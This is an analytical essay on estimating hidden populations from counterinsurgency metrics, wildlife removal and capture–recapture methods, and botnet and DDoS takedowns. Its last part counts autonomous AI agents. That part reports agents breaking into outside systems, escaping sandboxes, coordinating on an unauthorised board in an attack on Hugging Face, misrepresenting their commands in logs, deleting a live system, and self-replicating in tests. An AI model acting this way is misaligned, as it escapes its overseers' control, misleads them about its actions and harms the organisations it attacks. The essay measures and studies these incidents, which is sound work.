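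Outcome data also let researchers compare strategies. Dell and Querubin compared nearby hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. On one side, the US Army relied on heavy firepower; on the other, the Marines placed small units in villages and supported development work. Hamlets on the Marines' side had fewer attacks and were less likely to have a Viet Cong presence. Other differences between the Army and the Marines may have contributed to this, but a body count could not have supported the comparison.

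### District control in Afghanistan

Resolute Support, the NATO mission in Afghanistan, used a simpler measure. Its regional commands rated each of 407 districts as controlled or influenced by the government, contested, or controlled or influenced by the insurgents. Staff then added up the districts and their populations in each category. In November 2017, General John Nicholson, who led the mission, called these assessments a key metric. According to *Operation Oversight* (2019), a podcast from the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), he and President Ashraf Ghani wanted the government to control 80 per cent of the population by the end of 2019.

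The government's share of districts fell from 72 per cent in November 2015 to 54 per cent in October 2018, according to KUOW's *The U.S. public will no longer have a key data point*. Its share of the population was about 63 per cent in the last published figures. This was higher than its share of districts because the government tended to hold the more populous ones, so officials could cite either a bare majority of districts or nearly two-thirds of the people.

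Marine Corps Times' *Classified or nonexistent* reports that in May 2017 the mission told SIGAR it was improving the method by making it more subjective and relying on the informed opinions of regional commanders. Changing the method partway through makes it hard to know how much of the 18-point fall reflects real change in the districts, even though commanders may well assess a district more accurately than a formula would.

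In March 2019 the mission told SIGAR that it had stopped assessing district control. SIGAR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2019) records the mission's explanation that the assessments had been "of limited decision-making value" to its new commander, General Scott Miller. The command had no other source of information on control at district level. FDD's Long War Journal (2019) notes that Miller's stated goal was a political settlement.

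Miller had a reasonable case. If a war will end in negotiations, a district that changes hands may not affect the commander's next decision, and officers might fight for unimportant ground to meet a target of 80 per cent. But territory affects what each side can demand in negotiations. The US Defense Department itself had attributed rising violence to both sides trying to strengthen their positions at the talks. Congress and the public also had to decide whether to keep paying for Afghan forces that had already cost $83 billion.

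SIGAR said the assessments were the only unclassified figures from the mission that had consistently tracked changes in security, according to Small Wars Journal's *Latest SIGAR Quarterly Report Now Online* (2019). SIGAR did not claim that they could show whether the strategy was working. Heather Robinson, its security analyst, knew of few other cases in which the military had dropped such an important measure without replacing it.

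The remaining figures mostly measured violence. Enemy attacks between November 2018 and January 2019 were 19 per cent higher than in the previous three months, and Afghan forces' casualties from December to February were 31 per cent higher than a year earlier. Such increases could mean the Taliban were advancing or the government was fighting harder to retake ground. The control figures would have helped to show which. Those figures had at least indicated the direction of the war correctly, since the Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021.

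### Why low violence is ambiguous

Violence is often worst where neither side is in full control. A government that controls a village can arrest its enemies, and insurgents who control one can usually get obedience with threats. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, which used HES data, found that killings of civilians depended on how much control each side had over the territory.

Suppose a district has 5 attacks a month under firm government control, 40 when contested and 2 under firm insurgent control. A province with ten contested districts then has 400 attacks a month. That total drops to 50 if the government wins all ten districts and to 20 if the insurgents do. An official who judged the campaign by attacks alone would therefore rate an insurgent victory above a government one.

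Low violence can also mean that the adversary is waiting for the troops to leave, as the Viet Cong may have been during Operation Fairfax.

The HES recorded some of the information needed to tell these situations apart, namely who collected taxes and whether the Viet Cong had an active organisation.

| Why violence is low | Who collects taxes | Adversary's organisation | Likely result if troops leave |
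|---|---|---|---|
| The government has won | The government | Broken up | Little change |
| The adversary rules | The adversary | Open and active | Little change |
| The adversary is waiting | The government, perhaps with secret payments to the adversary | Hidden or nearby | Violence returns |

A government victory and a pause by the adversary are the hardest to tell apart, because they can look the same until the troops leave. A government could withdraw troops from a few districts first and compare them with similar districts where troops stayed, but the people in the districts the troops left would bear the risk.

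Violence is sometimes low for reasons unrelated to either side's strength. In the first three months of 2019, the United Nations recorded 1,773 civilian casualties in Afghanistan, 23 per cent fewer than in the same period of 2018. It did not know whether the drop was due to a change in the armed groups' tactics or to an unusually hard winter. Casualties over the six months from October to March were about the same as a year earlier, because the end of 2018 had been so violent.

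Homicide is the usual outcome measure for campaigns against traffickers in Mexico, including in the studies of leader removal. A cartel that drives its rivals out of a city may need to kill fewer people, so homicides can fall as its hold gets stronger. Homicide totals also depend on someone finding the body and an official classifying the death as a homicide. An analyst therefore has to look at homicides together with disappearances and with violent deaths that officials have classified otherwise.

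Suppose a state records these figures:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Homicides | 1,000 | 800 |
| People who disappeared and are still missing | 200 | 350 |
| Violent deaths of undetermined cause | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 1,300 | 1,300 |

Recorded homicides have fallen by 20 per cent. If every disappearance and undetermined death was a homicide, the true total has not changed. If half of these cases were homicides, the total has fallen from 1,150 to 1,050, or about 9 per cent.

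Adding homicides, missing people and undetermined deaths together would be wrong too, because some missing people are alive and some undetermined deaths are accidents or suicides. The latest year's figures may also change as families report disappearances late or investigators identify bodies. A government that wants credit for a fall in homicides should publish all three series, keep its definitions fixed and report how many deaths it has reclassified.

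### Indirect signs

The counterinsurgency specialist David Kilcullen recommends indirect indicators, such as how often civilians volunteer tips and what it costs to transport goods. These are appealing because people reveal what they believe through choices that could hurt them. A villager who reports a bomb is trusting the police to protect him. A lorry driver charges more if he expects ambushes or bribes at checkpoints, and he has a better reason to judge the road correctly than an officer reporting on it.

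Tips are ambiguous in the same way as violence. A district may produce none because the insurgents have gone, or because they kill informers. If tips rise from 20 a month to 60, more people may trust the police, or there may be more insurgents to report. Paying for information can also attract false reports. Transport prices change with fuel prices, and they may fall when insurgents take over a whole road and replace several groups' bribes with one predictable toll.

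This remedy relies on indirect signs, such as tips and lorry fares, which lack a direct link to the outcome. Interpreting each sign takes local knowledge, so a national average would mean very little. The signs are most useful when several change together for reasons an analyst can check. Even then, adversaries who learn which signs officials are watching can try to manipulate them.

### Assessment from local context

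Ben Connable argues in *Embracing the Fog of War* for assessment based on local context instead of standard national measures. A grade of C means different things in a village with a land dispute and in one beside an infiltration route, and a written account can explain the difference. The HES study gives this idea some support, though the sample was only 40 advisers. Of those who knew some Vietnamese, 56 per cent had above-average awareness of their district's non-military problems, compared with 32 per cent of the others.

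Local accounts are harder to compare and easier to slant. Officials in the capital will find it difficult to contradict a commander who writes that his district is making progress "in context", especially if he chooses what context to include. A legislature dividing money among hundreds of districts cannot read a long account of each one every month.

Dell and Querubin's study is the best argument for keeping some standard data. They could detect the harm from bombing only because advisers had answered the same questions about thousands of hamlets. Each adviser might have described the damage in his own district well, but he could not have known what would have happened there without the bombs. A sensible compromise would be to keep a few fixed questions and require advisers to explain every changed answer in writing. This would take more of their time and might lead them to copy last month's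 explanation.

### Institutions that can use the answer

Jonathan Schroden argues that assessments fail because of institutions as well as metrics. Even a good measure is useless if officers are afraid to report bad news or nobody with authority has to act on it. Vietnam fits this argument well. The HES already held the answers that later showed bombing to be counterproductive while planners were using it to choose where to bomb. Pool and colleagues had already advised the army to judge its advisers on candour and accuracy instead of progress, and to let them lower a grade without justifying it to their superiors.

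The failure extended beyond the military. SIGAR reviewed two decades of reconstruction contracts in Afghanistan and found that US agencies had emphasized tracking activities and outputs far more than assessing outcomes.

Institutional reform is slow, and it does not provide a measure of outcome. An honest staff with a clear mandate would still have to decide whether a quiet district was safe. A body independent of the command may also still depend on it for information. SIGAR was free to publish unwelcome figures on district control but could not produce them, so it lost them when Resolute Support stopped making the assessments.

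## Estimating a population that hides

When nobody will supply an outcome figure, an analyst can sometimes use the number of adversaries a campaign has removed to estimate how many are left. Biologists do this with fish, cats and pigs. The method requires the detection probability, which is the chance that a given search finds a given member of the hidden population, and a record of how hard people searched.

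### The removal method

Suppose police make three equally thorough sweeps for members of a hidden group and catch 500 people, then 400, then 320. Each catch is 80 per cent of the one before. If nobody has joined or left the group and its members are all equally easy to find, the catch can only have fallen because fewer people were left to catch. Each sweep must therefore have caught 20 per cent of those still at large:

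*starting population = first catch ÷ detection probability = 500 ÷ 0.20 = 2,500*

The three sweeps caught 1,220 people, which leaves 1,280.

The estimate is only as good as its assumptions, which three catches cannot test. The assumptions in every row of this table produce the same catches of 500, 400 and 320.

| What is happening | Starting population | Share each sweep catches | Joined between sweeps | Left |
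|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | 2,500 | 20%, 20%, 20% | None | 1,280 |
| Members learn to hide | 5,000 | 10%, 8.9%, 7.8% | None | 3,780 |
| 2,000 members live where police never look | 4,500 | 20% of the other 2,500 | None | 3,280 |
| The group replaces some losses | 1,667 | 30%, 30%, 30% | 167, then 133 | 747 |

If members learn to hide, almost three times as many may remain as the method estimates. Members beyond the reach of every sweep do not affect the catch, so there could be any number of them. Recruits cause the opposite error because they slow the fall in the catch, which makes the police look less effective and the group look larger than they really are.

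Small streams are a good place to test the method because researchers can close off both ends with nets. Peterson, Thurow and Guzevich (2004), in *An Evaluation of Multipass Electrofishing for Estimating the Abundance of Stream-Dwelling Salmonids*, tested it in 43 streams in Idaho and Montana. They stunned trout with an electric current, clipped a fin on each, released them, and fished the same stretch repeatedly one to three days later. Because they knew how many marked fish were in the water, the share they recaptured directly measured detection probability.

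The first pass caught an average of 28 per cent of the marked fish. The share fell steeply with each later pass, apparently because the fish were reacting to the current. Under the removal method, a shrinking catch implies that few fish are left. Peterson and colleagues report that the method underestimated the number of fish by an average of 88 per cent. This must be a percentage of the estimate, because an estimate cannot be lower than the catch and the first pass alone caught more than 12 per cent of the fish. The streams therefore held nearly twice as many fish as the method estimated.

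The method can fail even if no fish learns anything. In *Bayesian removal estimation of a population size under unequal catchability*, Mäntyniemi, Romakkaniemi and Arjas reanalysed a 1977 experiment in which Bohlin and Sundström put 150 young trout into each of three closed stretches of stream and fished each stretch up to 20 times. In one stretch the first three catches were 62, 26 and 17. A population of 120 with a detection probability of 50 per cent would give 60, 30 and 15, so the method fits the catches very well but gives an answer 30 fish too low, because the trout that were easiest to catch were caught first.

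Mäntyniemi and colleagues got close to the true number by allowing for the possibility that some fish were harder to catch than others, but they needed many more than four passes. When they assumed all the fish were equally easy to catch, their estimates looked very precise but were still too low after 20 passes.

The method can also work well, as it did with the feral cats of San Nicolas Island, off California. The hunters' effort varied from week to week, so Ramsey, Parkes and colleagues (2010), in *Quantifying the success of feral cat eradication, San Nicolas Island, California*, related each week's catch to the number of traps in use and the distance tracking dogs covered. After the hunters removed 57 cats, their model gave a 95 per cent chance that between one and four were left. The hunters then found two more, and searched 270 kilometres for tracks and other signs without finding any.

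Conditions on San Nicolas were close to ideal because the traps covered the whole island, few if any kittens were born during the hunt, and no cats could walk in from elsewhere. A campaign against people rarely has any of these advantages, but it could copy the method used with the marked fish. Customs managers could send dummy cargoes past inspectors and count how many the inspectors stop. The result would apply only to smugglers who hide their cargo about as well as the testers did.

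### Capture–recapture

Capture–recapture compares two separate observations of the same population, and nobody has to remove anything. Suppose one network of sensors sees 100 infected computers in a week, another sees 80, and 20 machines appear in both. The first network saw 20 of the second network's 80 machines, or a quarter. If it sees a quarter of all infected machines, then its 100 are a quarter of the total:

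*100 × 80 ÷ 20 = 400*

The two networks have seen 160 different machines between them, so another 240 have escaped both.

An overlap of only 20 makes the estimate imprecise. *Assessment of bias and precision among simple closed population mark-recapture estimators* presents Chapman's version, which corrects for small samples by adding 1 to each count and subtracting 1 from the result. The corrected estimate here is 389, and the usual error formula gives a range of about 265 to 515.

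That range is valid only if the assumptions hold. *Capture Recapture Models* (Pollock, 1981) lists several, including equal catchability (every member is equally likely to appear in a given sample) and closure (nobody joins or leaves between samples). Equal catchability fails when some members are easier for both networks to see. Suppose there are really 600 infected machines, 100 noisy and 500 quiet.

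| | Machines | First network sees | Second network sees | Both see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 100 | 50 (50%) | 30 (30%) | 15 |
| Quiet | 500 | 50 (10%) | 50 (10%) | 5 |
| Total | 600 | 100 | 80 | 20 |

The totals are the same as before, so the estimate is still 400, which is 200 too low. The noisy machines turn up in both networks so often that the networks seem to cover more of the population than they do.

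The estimate can also be too high. Two networks that watch different countries will detect few of the same machines, even if each covers its own country well. Analysts may also fail to recognise a machine they have already seen. If they identify machines by internet address and half of the 20 shared machines have changed address, they will find only ten matches and estimate 800. The best pair of sensors would miss machines for unrelated reasons, so that a machine able to avoid one would be no more likely to avoid the other.

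### When a search finds nothing

Builder's border guards caught no smugglers, which could have meant either success or failure. Knowing the probability of detection helps to tell which. If a search has a chance *d* of finding each member and *k* members are left, the chance of missing all of them is *(1 − d)ᵏ*.

| Members left | Search finds each with 20% chance | With 5% chance | With 1% chance |
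|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | Under 0.01% | 8% | 61% |
| 200 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 13% |

A search with a one-in-five chance of finding each member of a population would almost certainly find at least one if 50 were left, but it would miss a lone survivor four times out of five. Searchers would need to complete 14 such searches without finding anyone to bring the chance of missing one survivor below 5 per cent. The calculation for a group assumes that finding one member is independent of finding another. If ten people are hiding in one building, a search that misses the building misses all ten, and the chance of finding nobody is closer to 80 per cent than to the 11 per cent expected if each could be found independently.

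Managers usually want to know something slightly different, which is how likely it is that nobody is left now that a search has found nothing. This also depends on how likely success was before the search. Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, a review of how to declare an eradication complete, combine the two with Bayes' theorem. If *P* is the earlier probability that none were left and *M* is the chance that the search would miss a survivor, then:

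*probability that none are left = P ÷ (P + (1 − P) × M)*

Suppose managers think there is a 50 per cent chance that they have succeeded, and then run a search that would find a survivor 90 per cent of the time. If it finds nothing, their confidence should rise to 91 per cent. Managers who start at 80 per cent can reach the same confidence with a search that would find a survivor only 60 per cent of the time.

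The starting probability matters a great deal and is easy to abuse. Ramsey and colleagues imagine two islands where managers have tried to poison all the rats. The bait covers all of the first island but leaves large gaps on the second, so if the same search finds no rats on either, it should give more confidence that they are gone from the first. An outsider can check bait coverage, but in a war or a police operation, the starting probability may come from the commander who ran the campaign and wants to declare it finished.

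One way around this is to search so thoroughly that the starting probability hardly matters. On Santa Cruz Island, also off California, hunters killed 5,036 feral pigs in a two-year, $5 million programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Island pig eradication completed*. Neither that total nor a hunt that found no pigs could show whether any were left. *Facing the dilemma at eradication's end* (2007) points out that surviving pigs might have become better at escaping detection.

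Ramsey, Parkes and Morrison (2009), in *Quantifying eradication success*, used the hunting records to work out how the chance of finding a pig rose with search effort. They then calculated how much searching without a sighting would justify calling the eradication a success. The answer depended heavily on how likely success seemed before the search, unless searchers covered more than 30 kilometres per square kilometre from the air, or 38 on the ground. The ground figure is equivalent to walking the area in parallel lines about 26 metres apart. However, the detection figures came from pigs that hunters had killed, so they may have been too high for a particularly wary survivor.

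Officials in South Australia faced the same decision on the much larger Kangaroo Island, which covers 4,405 square kilometres. On 10 June 2026 they declared it free of feral pigs after two years of surveillance without a detection (ConservationBytes' *World’s largest successful island-wide eradication of invasive pigs* (2026), by a member of the programme's advisory committee). Two years without a detection is a common rule of thumb for declaring an animal eradicated. Ramsey and colleagues object to such rules because they ignore the cost of being wrong. The Kangaroo Island programme actively searched the areas where pigs were most likely to be, but the announcement doesn't estimate how likely the programme was to find a last survivor.

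How sure managers need to be that a population is gone depends on what a mistake would cost. For the San Nicolas cats, Ramsey and colleagues calculated that 75 kilometres of searching would minimise the combined cost of searching too long and declaring success too early. The actual search covered more than three times that distance. If a population can regrow from a handful of members, a false declaration may waste most of what the campaign has spent. Even a correct count of zero may not last for an insurgent group, because new members can cross a border more easily than cats can reach an island.

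### The size of a botnet

A botnet is a set of computers infected with malicious software and controlled remotely. Estimates of a botnet's size can vary widely, even though its machines have to contact their controller for orders, which should make them easier to count. Network Computing's *Flashback Shows Need For Better Botnet Measurements* reports that counts of Flashback, a botnet of infected Apple Macs, ranged on a single day from just over half a million machines to 1 million. One security firm later reported a drop to tens of thousands, while another found 700,000 machines still calling in. An official could have used the first firm's figure to claim that the clean-up had almost finished, or the second's to claim that it had barely started.

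Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues (2007) argue that much of the confusion comes from the term "botnet size", which nobody had defined properly. They distinguish a botnet's footprint, meaning all the machines it has infected, from its live population, meaning the machines connected to the control channel at the same time. They say the live population indicates how much harm the operator could order.

Suppose a botnet infects 1,000 machines a day and each owner cleans the machine after ten days. The live population stays at about 10,000, but the footprint, the total number of machines ever infected, reaches about 365,000 after a year. If a campaign gets owners to clean their machines after five days instead, the live population halves to 5,000, but the footprint grows as fast as before and so doesn't reflect the improvement.

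Counting by internet address adds another source of error. A machine that gets a new address every day can look like 30 machines by the end of the month, while an office full of infected computers may share a single address and look like one. The people counting may also prefer a large number. eWeek's *Botnet sizes exaggerated to gain more funding for defenses* describes a report in which the EU's network security agency warned that there was a lot of incentive to exaggerate. The agency noted that the usual estimates for Conficker, a worm that began to spread in 2008, ran from 7 million to 9 million machines.

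Conficker later became one of the best-measured botnets, because defenders took over the internet addresses it contacted for orders. This sinkhole, as it is known, cut the attackers off and recorded the machines that contacted it. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used these records to study how quickly people cleaned up their computers. The attackers had abandoned the botnet, so almost no new infections were replacing the machines it lost. Even so, the researchers found that nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

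Asghari and colleagues calculated a median rate of decline equivalent to 37 per cent a year, so the number of infected machines took about 18 months to halve. They suspected that some of this decline came from people buying new computers or upgrading their operating systems, which they would have done anyway.

The number of machines infected with Conficker therefore no longer indicated how much harm it could do. The sinkhole quickly took control away from the attackers but did not clean any machines, so a count of infected machines would have made the defenders look much less successful than they were. The count would still have been worth keeping, because a machine that has gone unpatched for six years is open to the next attacker.

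### Takedowns of DDoS-for-hire sites

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks for a few dollars a month, often to people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. On 14 December 2022 the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 web domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domains, belonging to 11 booters. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues helped the police monitor the market, then measured the effects of the seizures in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025).

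| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that came back | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to come back | 19 hours | 42 hours |

The authorities had already seized nine of the 11 booters once, in the first operation. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators. If so, the easiest booters to remove went first, as with the trout, and a forecast based on the December results would have greatly overestimated the effect of the May takedowns. Operators had also learned to recover faster. In May, the nine that had been seized before needed a median of one hour to get a site running after registering a new domain, compared with eight hours in December for all returning booters with newly registered domains.

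The booters that returned after December had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the sites they replaced. By that measure the operation was a great success, but its purpose was to reduce attacks, and Vu and colleagues had four sources of data on those. Hopscotch and AmpPot are networks of decoy servers. Researchers also use such servers to detect AI agents. NETSCOUT, a security company, collects alerts from its customers, and most booters publish their own attack counts. The percentages below come from the study's statistical models, which account for the season and the long-term trend. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

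| Source | Weekly attacks before and after December 2022 | Effect, December 2022 | Effect, May 2023 | Christmas 2021, no takedown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 → 25,000 | −39%* | +27% | −37%* |
| AmpPot | 80,000 → 40,000 | −43%* | −33% | +24% |
| NETSCOUT, UDP attacks | 100,000 → 70,000 | −16%* | +3% | −18%* |
| NETSCOUT, TCP attacks | 300,000 → 240,000 | −1% | +3% | −20%* |
| Booters' own counts | 55 million → 45 million | −13%* | 0% | −9% |

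UDP and TCP are two ways of sending data over the internet, and booters are best known for UDP attacks. UDP attacks fell after the December seizures in every source that recorded them separately, but recovered within about six weeks.

Even this effect is uncertain, as the last column shows. Attacks often fall around Christmas, and in the Hopscotch data and NETSCOUT's UDP data the drop was about as large in 2021, when the police had seized nothing. The main evidence for a real effect comes from AmpPot and the booters' own counts, which showed no significant drop that year. The UDP attacks NETSCOUT recorded also reached their lowest level after the 2022 seizures. Vu and colleagues sensibly treat their December figures as an upper bound on what the takedown achieved.

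The May seizures had no significant effect in any source. As with a search that finds nothing, how much this tells us depends on how large an effect the data could have revealed. AmpPot's figures are so noisy that they fit anything from a 58 per cent fall to a 9 per cent rise. NETSCOUT's are steadier and make a fall in UDP attacks of more than about 10 per cent unlikely, but the company records only fairly serious attacks and may miss many of the short ones that booters sell.

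Attacks could recover while the seized booters struggled because seizing half of the sites removed less than half of the market's capacity. Two booters that accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks survived both operations, and new small ones opened. Even if the December seizures had cut attacks by 40 per cent for six weeks, they would have prevented only about as many attacks as normally occur in two and a half weeks.

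The police can fairly reply that those weeks were well chosen. Law enforcement usually times these operations for Christmas, when more people play games online and order attacks. Almost half of the booters seized in December never returned, and users of Hack Forums, a large hacking site, no longer seemed to believe that booters were legal. A short effect may be worth having if the police can repeat it, and in December 2024 they seized another 27 booters.

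A cheaper method may have worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts warning people who looked for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. According to earlier research that Vu and colleagues cite, the adverts cost a few thousand pounds, and attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The comparison with other countries makes this better evidence than a fall in one place over Christmas. The effect disappeared shortly after the adverts ended.

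## What can be counted about autonomous AI today

An autonomous AI population, whose agents run without authorisation and can start more agents, would be harder to count than a botnet. As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that one existed. However, AI agents have broken into companies and left their developers' test environments, and researchers and journalists have published figures for these events. Most of these figures are real counts, but working out what they count takes some care.

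### Breaking in, breaking out and staying out

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates several activities that news reports call "rogue AI". An agent breaks in when it enters a system it has no permission to use, as human hackers have done for decades. It breaks out when it leaves the sandbox, the restricted environment where its developer meant to keep it. Agents have done both. In October 2026, Sourbut still classed a full escape, in which an AI system sustains itself outside its developer's control, as hypothetical.

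Simonnet writes in *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents* that four organisations have reported agents compromising outside systems during evaluations. In one case, the agents escaped the sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw. In two others, the testers had left the internet connection open, so the agents could reach outside systems without escaping.

Only a full escape would create a population that the developer could not switch off. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a technology-risk nonprofit, describes such an escape in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) as an AI running on hardware that its developer does not control. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the same newspaper that the agents in recent incidents did what they were trained to do, inside sandboxes with extremely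 lax security. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) similarly reports that across dozens of breaches, people set the objective and the agents improvised the means. These accounts usefully correct stories about machines with plans of their own, but who set the objective matters less for counting, because an agent that kept adding others to finish an assigned task would still be part of an autonomous population.

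Zhou and Freeman, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, estimate in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that small models may be months away from replicating themselves on cheap internet-connected devices. In their tests, small models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them, while stronger models completed the whole process in a simplified setting. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, detected "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Either way, results from a test network are evidence of what models can do, not evidence that any are replicating themselves elsewhere.

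Unexplained failures are also poor evidence of autonomous AI. In November 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence could be behind a series of technology outages. International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that investigators linked the outages to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

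### What counts as one unit

Researchers need to decide what counts as one member before they can count a population. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) defines an AI population as a set of active AI systems, each called a unit. A system becomes a unit when it starts taking part in the population and can contribute to later attempts to add more units. Existing units may start a new system or recruit one that is already running. An agent and the subagents it assigns work to count as one unit if they all operate together as a single system. Copying a model's weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, adds a unit only if it results in another active system that can help add more.

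Suppose investigators trace a break-in by an AI system and find the following:

| What they count | Number |
|---|---|
| Online accounts the system used | 200 |
| Machines it broke into | 60 |
| Stored copies of the model | 20 |
| Processes running the model | 12 |
| Active AI systems | 3 |
| Active systems that can help add others (units) | 2 |

The 12 processes run on 12 machines and make up three systems, each spread over four machines. One system lacks the access it would need to help add others. Defenders could clean 52 of the 60 machines, report that they had recovered 87 per cent of them, and leave the other two systems running on the remaining eight.

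In real cases too, counting machines can overstate the number of AI units. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's experiments, researchers ran a single small model across 15 Android TV boxes. Those 15 machines count as at most one unit. The critics it cites object that the controlling model in Anthropic's experiments ran elsewhere. A captured device that depends on a model on another machine is not a separate unit either.

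Request counts are an even less reliable measure of how many agents are active. In October 2026 about 40 agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, after another company had given them an impossible task and told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports 36,411 requests in three hours, or about 900 for each agent. The number of accounts is no better as a measure. Google found a contractor building a platform to manage more than 100,000 accounts, with automated agents running thousands of fake personas, according to TechRadar's *Google says autonomous AI tools can now exploit fresh patches in minutes* (2026).

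Crawley and Tanaka's definition is the right one for judging whether a population is growing, but it is hard to apply from outside. An investigator who finds a running system may not be able to tell whether it could help add another. Deciding when several agents "act as one system" also takes judgement. Crawley and Tanaka mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematical problem. An analyst could count these as one system or 10,000. Either way, they had permission to run, so they would not belong to an autonomous population. Counts of machines are still useful for other purposes, such as cleanup, as they were with Conficker.

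### Decoy servers

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, runs decoy servers that look easy to hack and records who attacks them. It aims to detect agents driven by large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The servers display instructions addressed to a language model, such as a request to enter a particular command (Reworr and Volkov, 2025, *LLM Agent Honeypot*). A conventional hacking program should not understand the request, and a person who complied would need several seconds to read it and type. Palisade lists an attacker that complies as a "potential" AI agent, and as a "confirmed" one if it also responds at machine speed. Palisade's own test agents typically took 1.7 seconds.

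The project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, has totals up to December 2025.

| | Paper, January 2025 | Dashboard, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions with the servers | 8,130,731 | 16,629,593 |
| Potential AI agents | 8 | 14 |
| Potential agents per million interactions | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Confirmed AI agents | – | 3 |

These figures do not show clearly whether AI attacks became more or less common. Palisade found nearly three potential agents a month in the roughly three months the paper covers, and six over the next 11 months or so, about one every two months. That is a fall of about four-fifths in the monthly rate, but the servers were also receiving far less traffic of every kind. Detections per million interactions fell from 0.98 to 0.71, and with so few cases that difference could easily be chance.

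The 14 potential agents are 14 attempts from seven internet addresses. Three of those addresses made ten of the attempts, none of which Palisade confirmed, and two of the three are almost identical addresses in India. There may therefore be seven or fewer separate attackers. Repeated attempts also inflate the number of interactions. The ten busiest addresses made about 808,000 attempts, so a few persistent programs can make AI agents look rarer by attacking more often.

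Palisade also cannot tell who sent an agent. A criminal's tool or a student's experiment would pass the same tests as an agent nobody controlled. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that their servers receive only a small share of internet traffic and imitate one kind of service, so they may miss attackers who choose better-protected targets. The project is most useful as an alarm. If the number of confirmed agents rose from three to 300 while the servers stayed the same, other researchers could investigate why.

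### Transcripts that users share

The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looks for deception, scheming and other worrying behaviour in ordinary use of AI systems by searching conversations that users have posted publicly (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, *Signals in the Noise*, 2026). It found 698 incidents in over 183,000 shared transcripts, or about one in 260.

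People are more likely to post a conversation that surprised them, so that ratio does not mean that one conversation in 260 goes wrong. Suppose 100 of a million conversations contain an incident, and users post 20 per cent of those and 0.2 per cent of the rest. The Observatory would find 20 incidents in about 2,020 transcripts, a rate of 1 per cent, when the true rate is 0.01 per cent. If news coverage then led users to post 40 per cent of the incidents, the count would double with no change in how the AI systems behaved. The count would also rise if analysts searched the same transcripts more thoroughly or widened their definition of an incident.

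The Observatory does not depend on AI companies and can pick up behaviour that laboratory tests missed, but it mostly observes systems that somebody is using with permission. An AI system that had fully escaped would have no regular user to post its transcripts, though people it contacted might. Bollinger and colleagues describe another incident involving an authorised system. In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services coding agent that had been given a routine bug to fix deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The incident was serious, but it did not add to any autonomous population.

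### The agents in the Hugging Face attack

The most exact figures come from the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to AND Magazine's *Part 2*, investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that 1,206 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board they had no permission to use. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, estimated that about 700 of the agents, or 58 per cent, joined the attack.

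Because OpenAI had started the agents and logged what they did, the investigators could work out a share without using capture–recapture or any other method to estimate how many agents had stayed hidden. But the logs did not produce a timely count, as the attack ended on 13 July and OpenAI did not notice it until 19 July. The logs were not wholly reliable either. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had misrepresented the commands they were running.

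Reports of the attack also mix up different groups of agents. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) says that more than 1,000 agents escaped their isolated environments over several months. *AI Agents Already Escaped Their Cages* (Coleman, 2026) says that nearly 700 escaped in July, which is roughly how many investigators say joined the attack. A reader comparing the two reports might think that one of them had the size of the escape wrong.

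Whether these agents were a population depends on how much weight one gives recruitment. Crawley and Tanaka treat the incident as an example of agents adding to their numbers by recruiting systems that were already running. Axios reports that the agents also rebuilt their communication network within two days, which shows some ability to recover. But OpenAI had started them, and the attack is not evidence that they could have kept running without OpenAI's computers.

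In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. If he is right, the company had lost control of machines it still owned, and the line between breaking out and full escape is less clear than Sourbut's categories suggest. Sourbut, however, used the same attack as his main example and did not count it as a full escape.

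### Incidents found by disclosure and by luck

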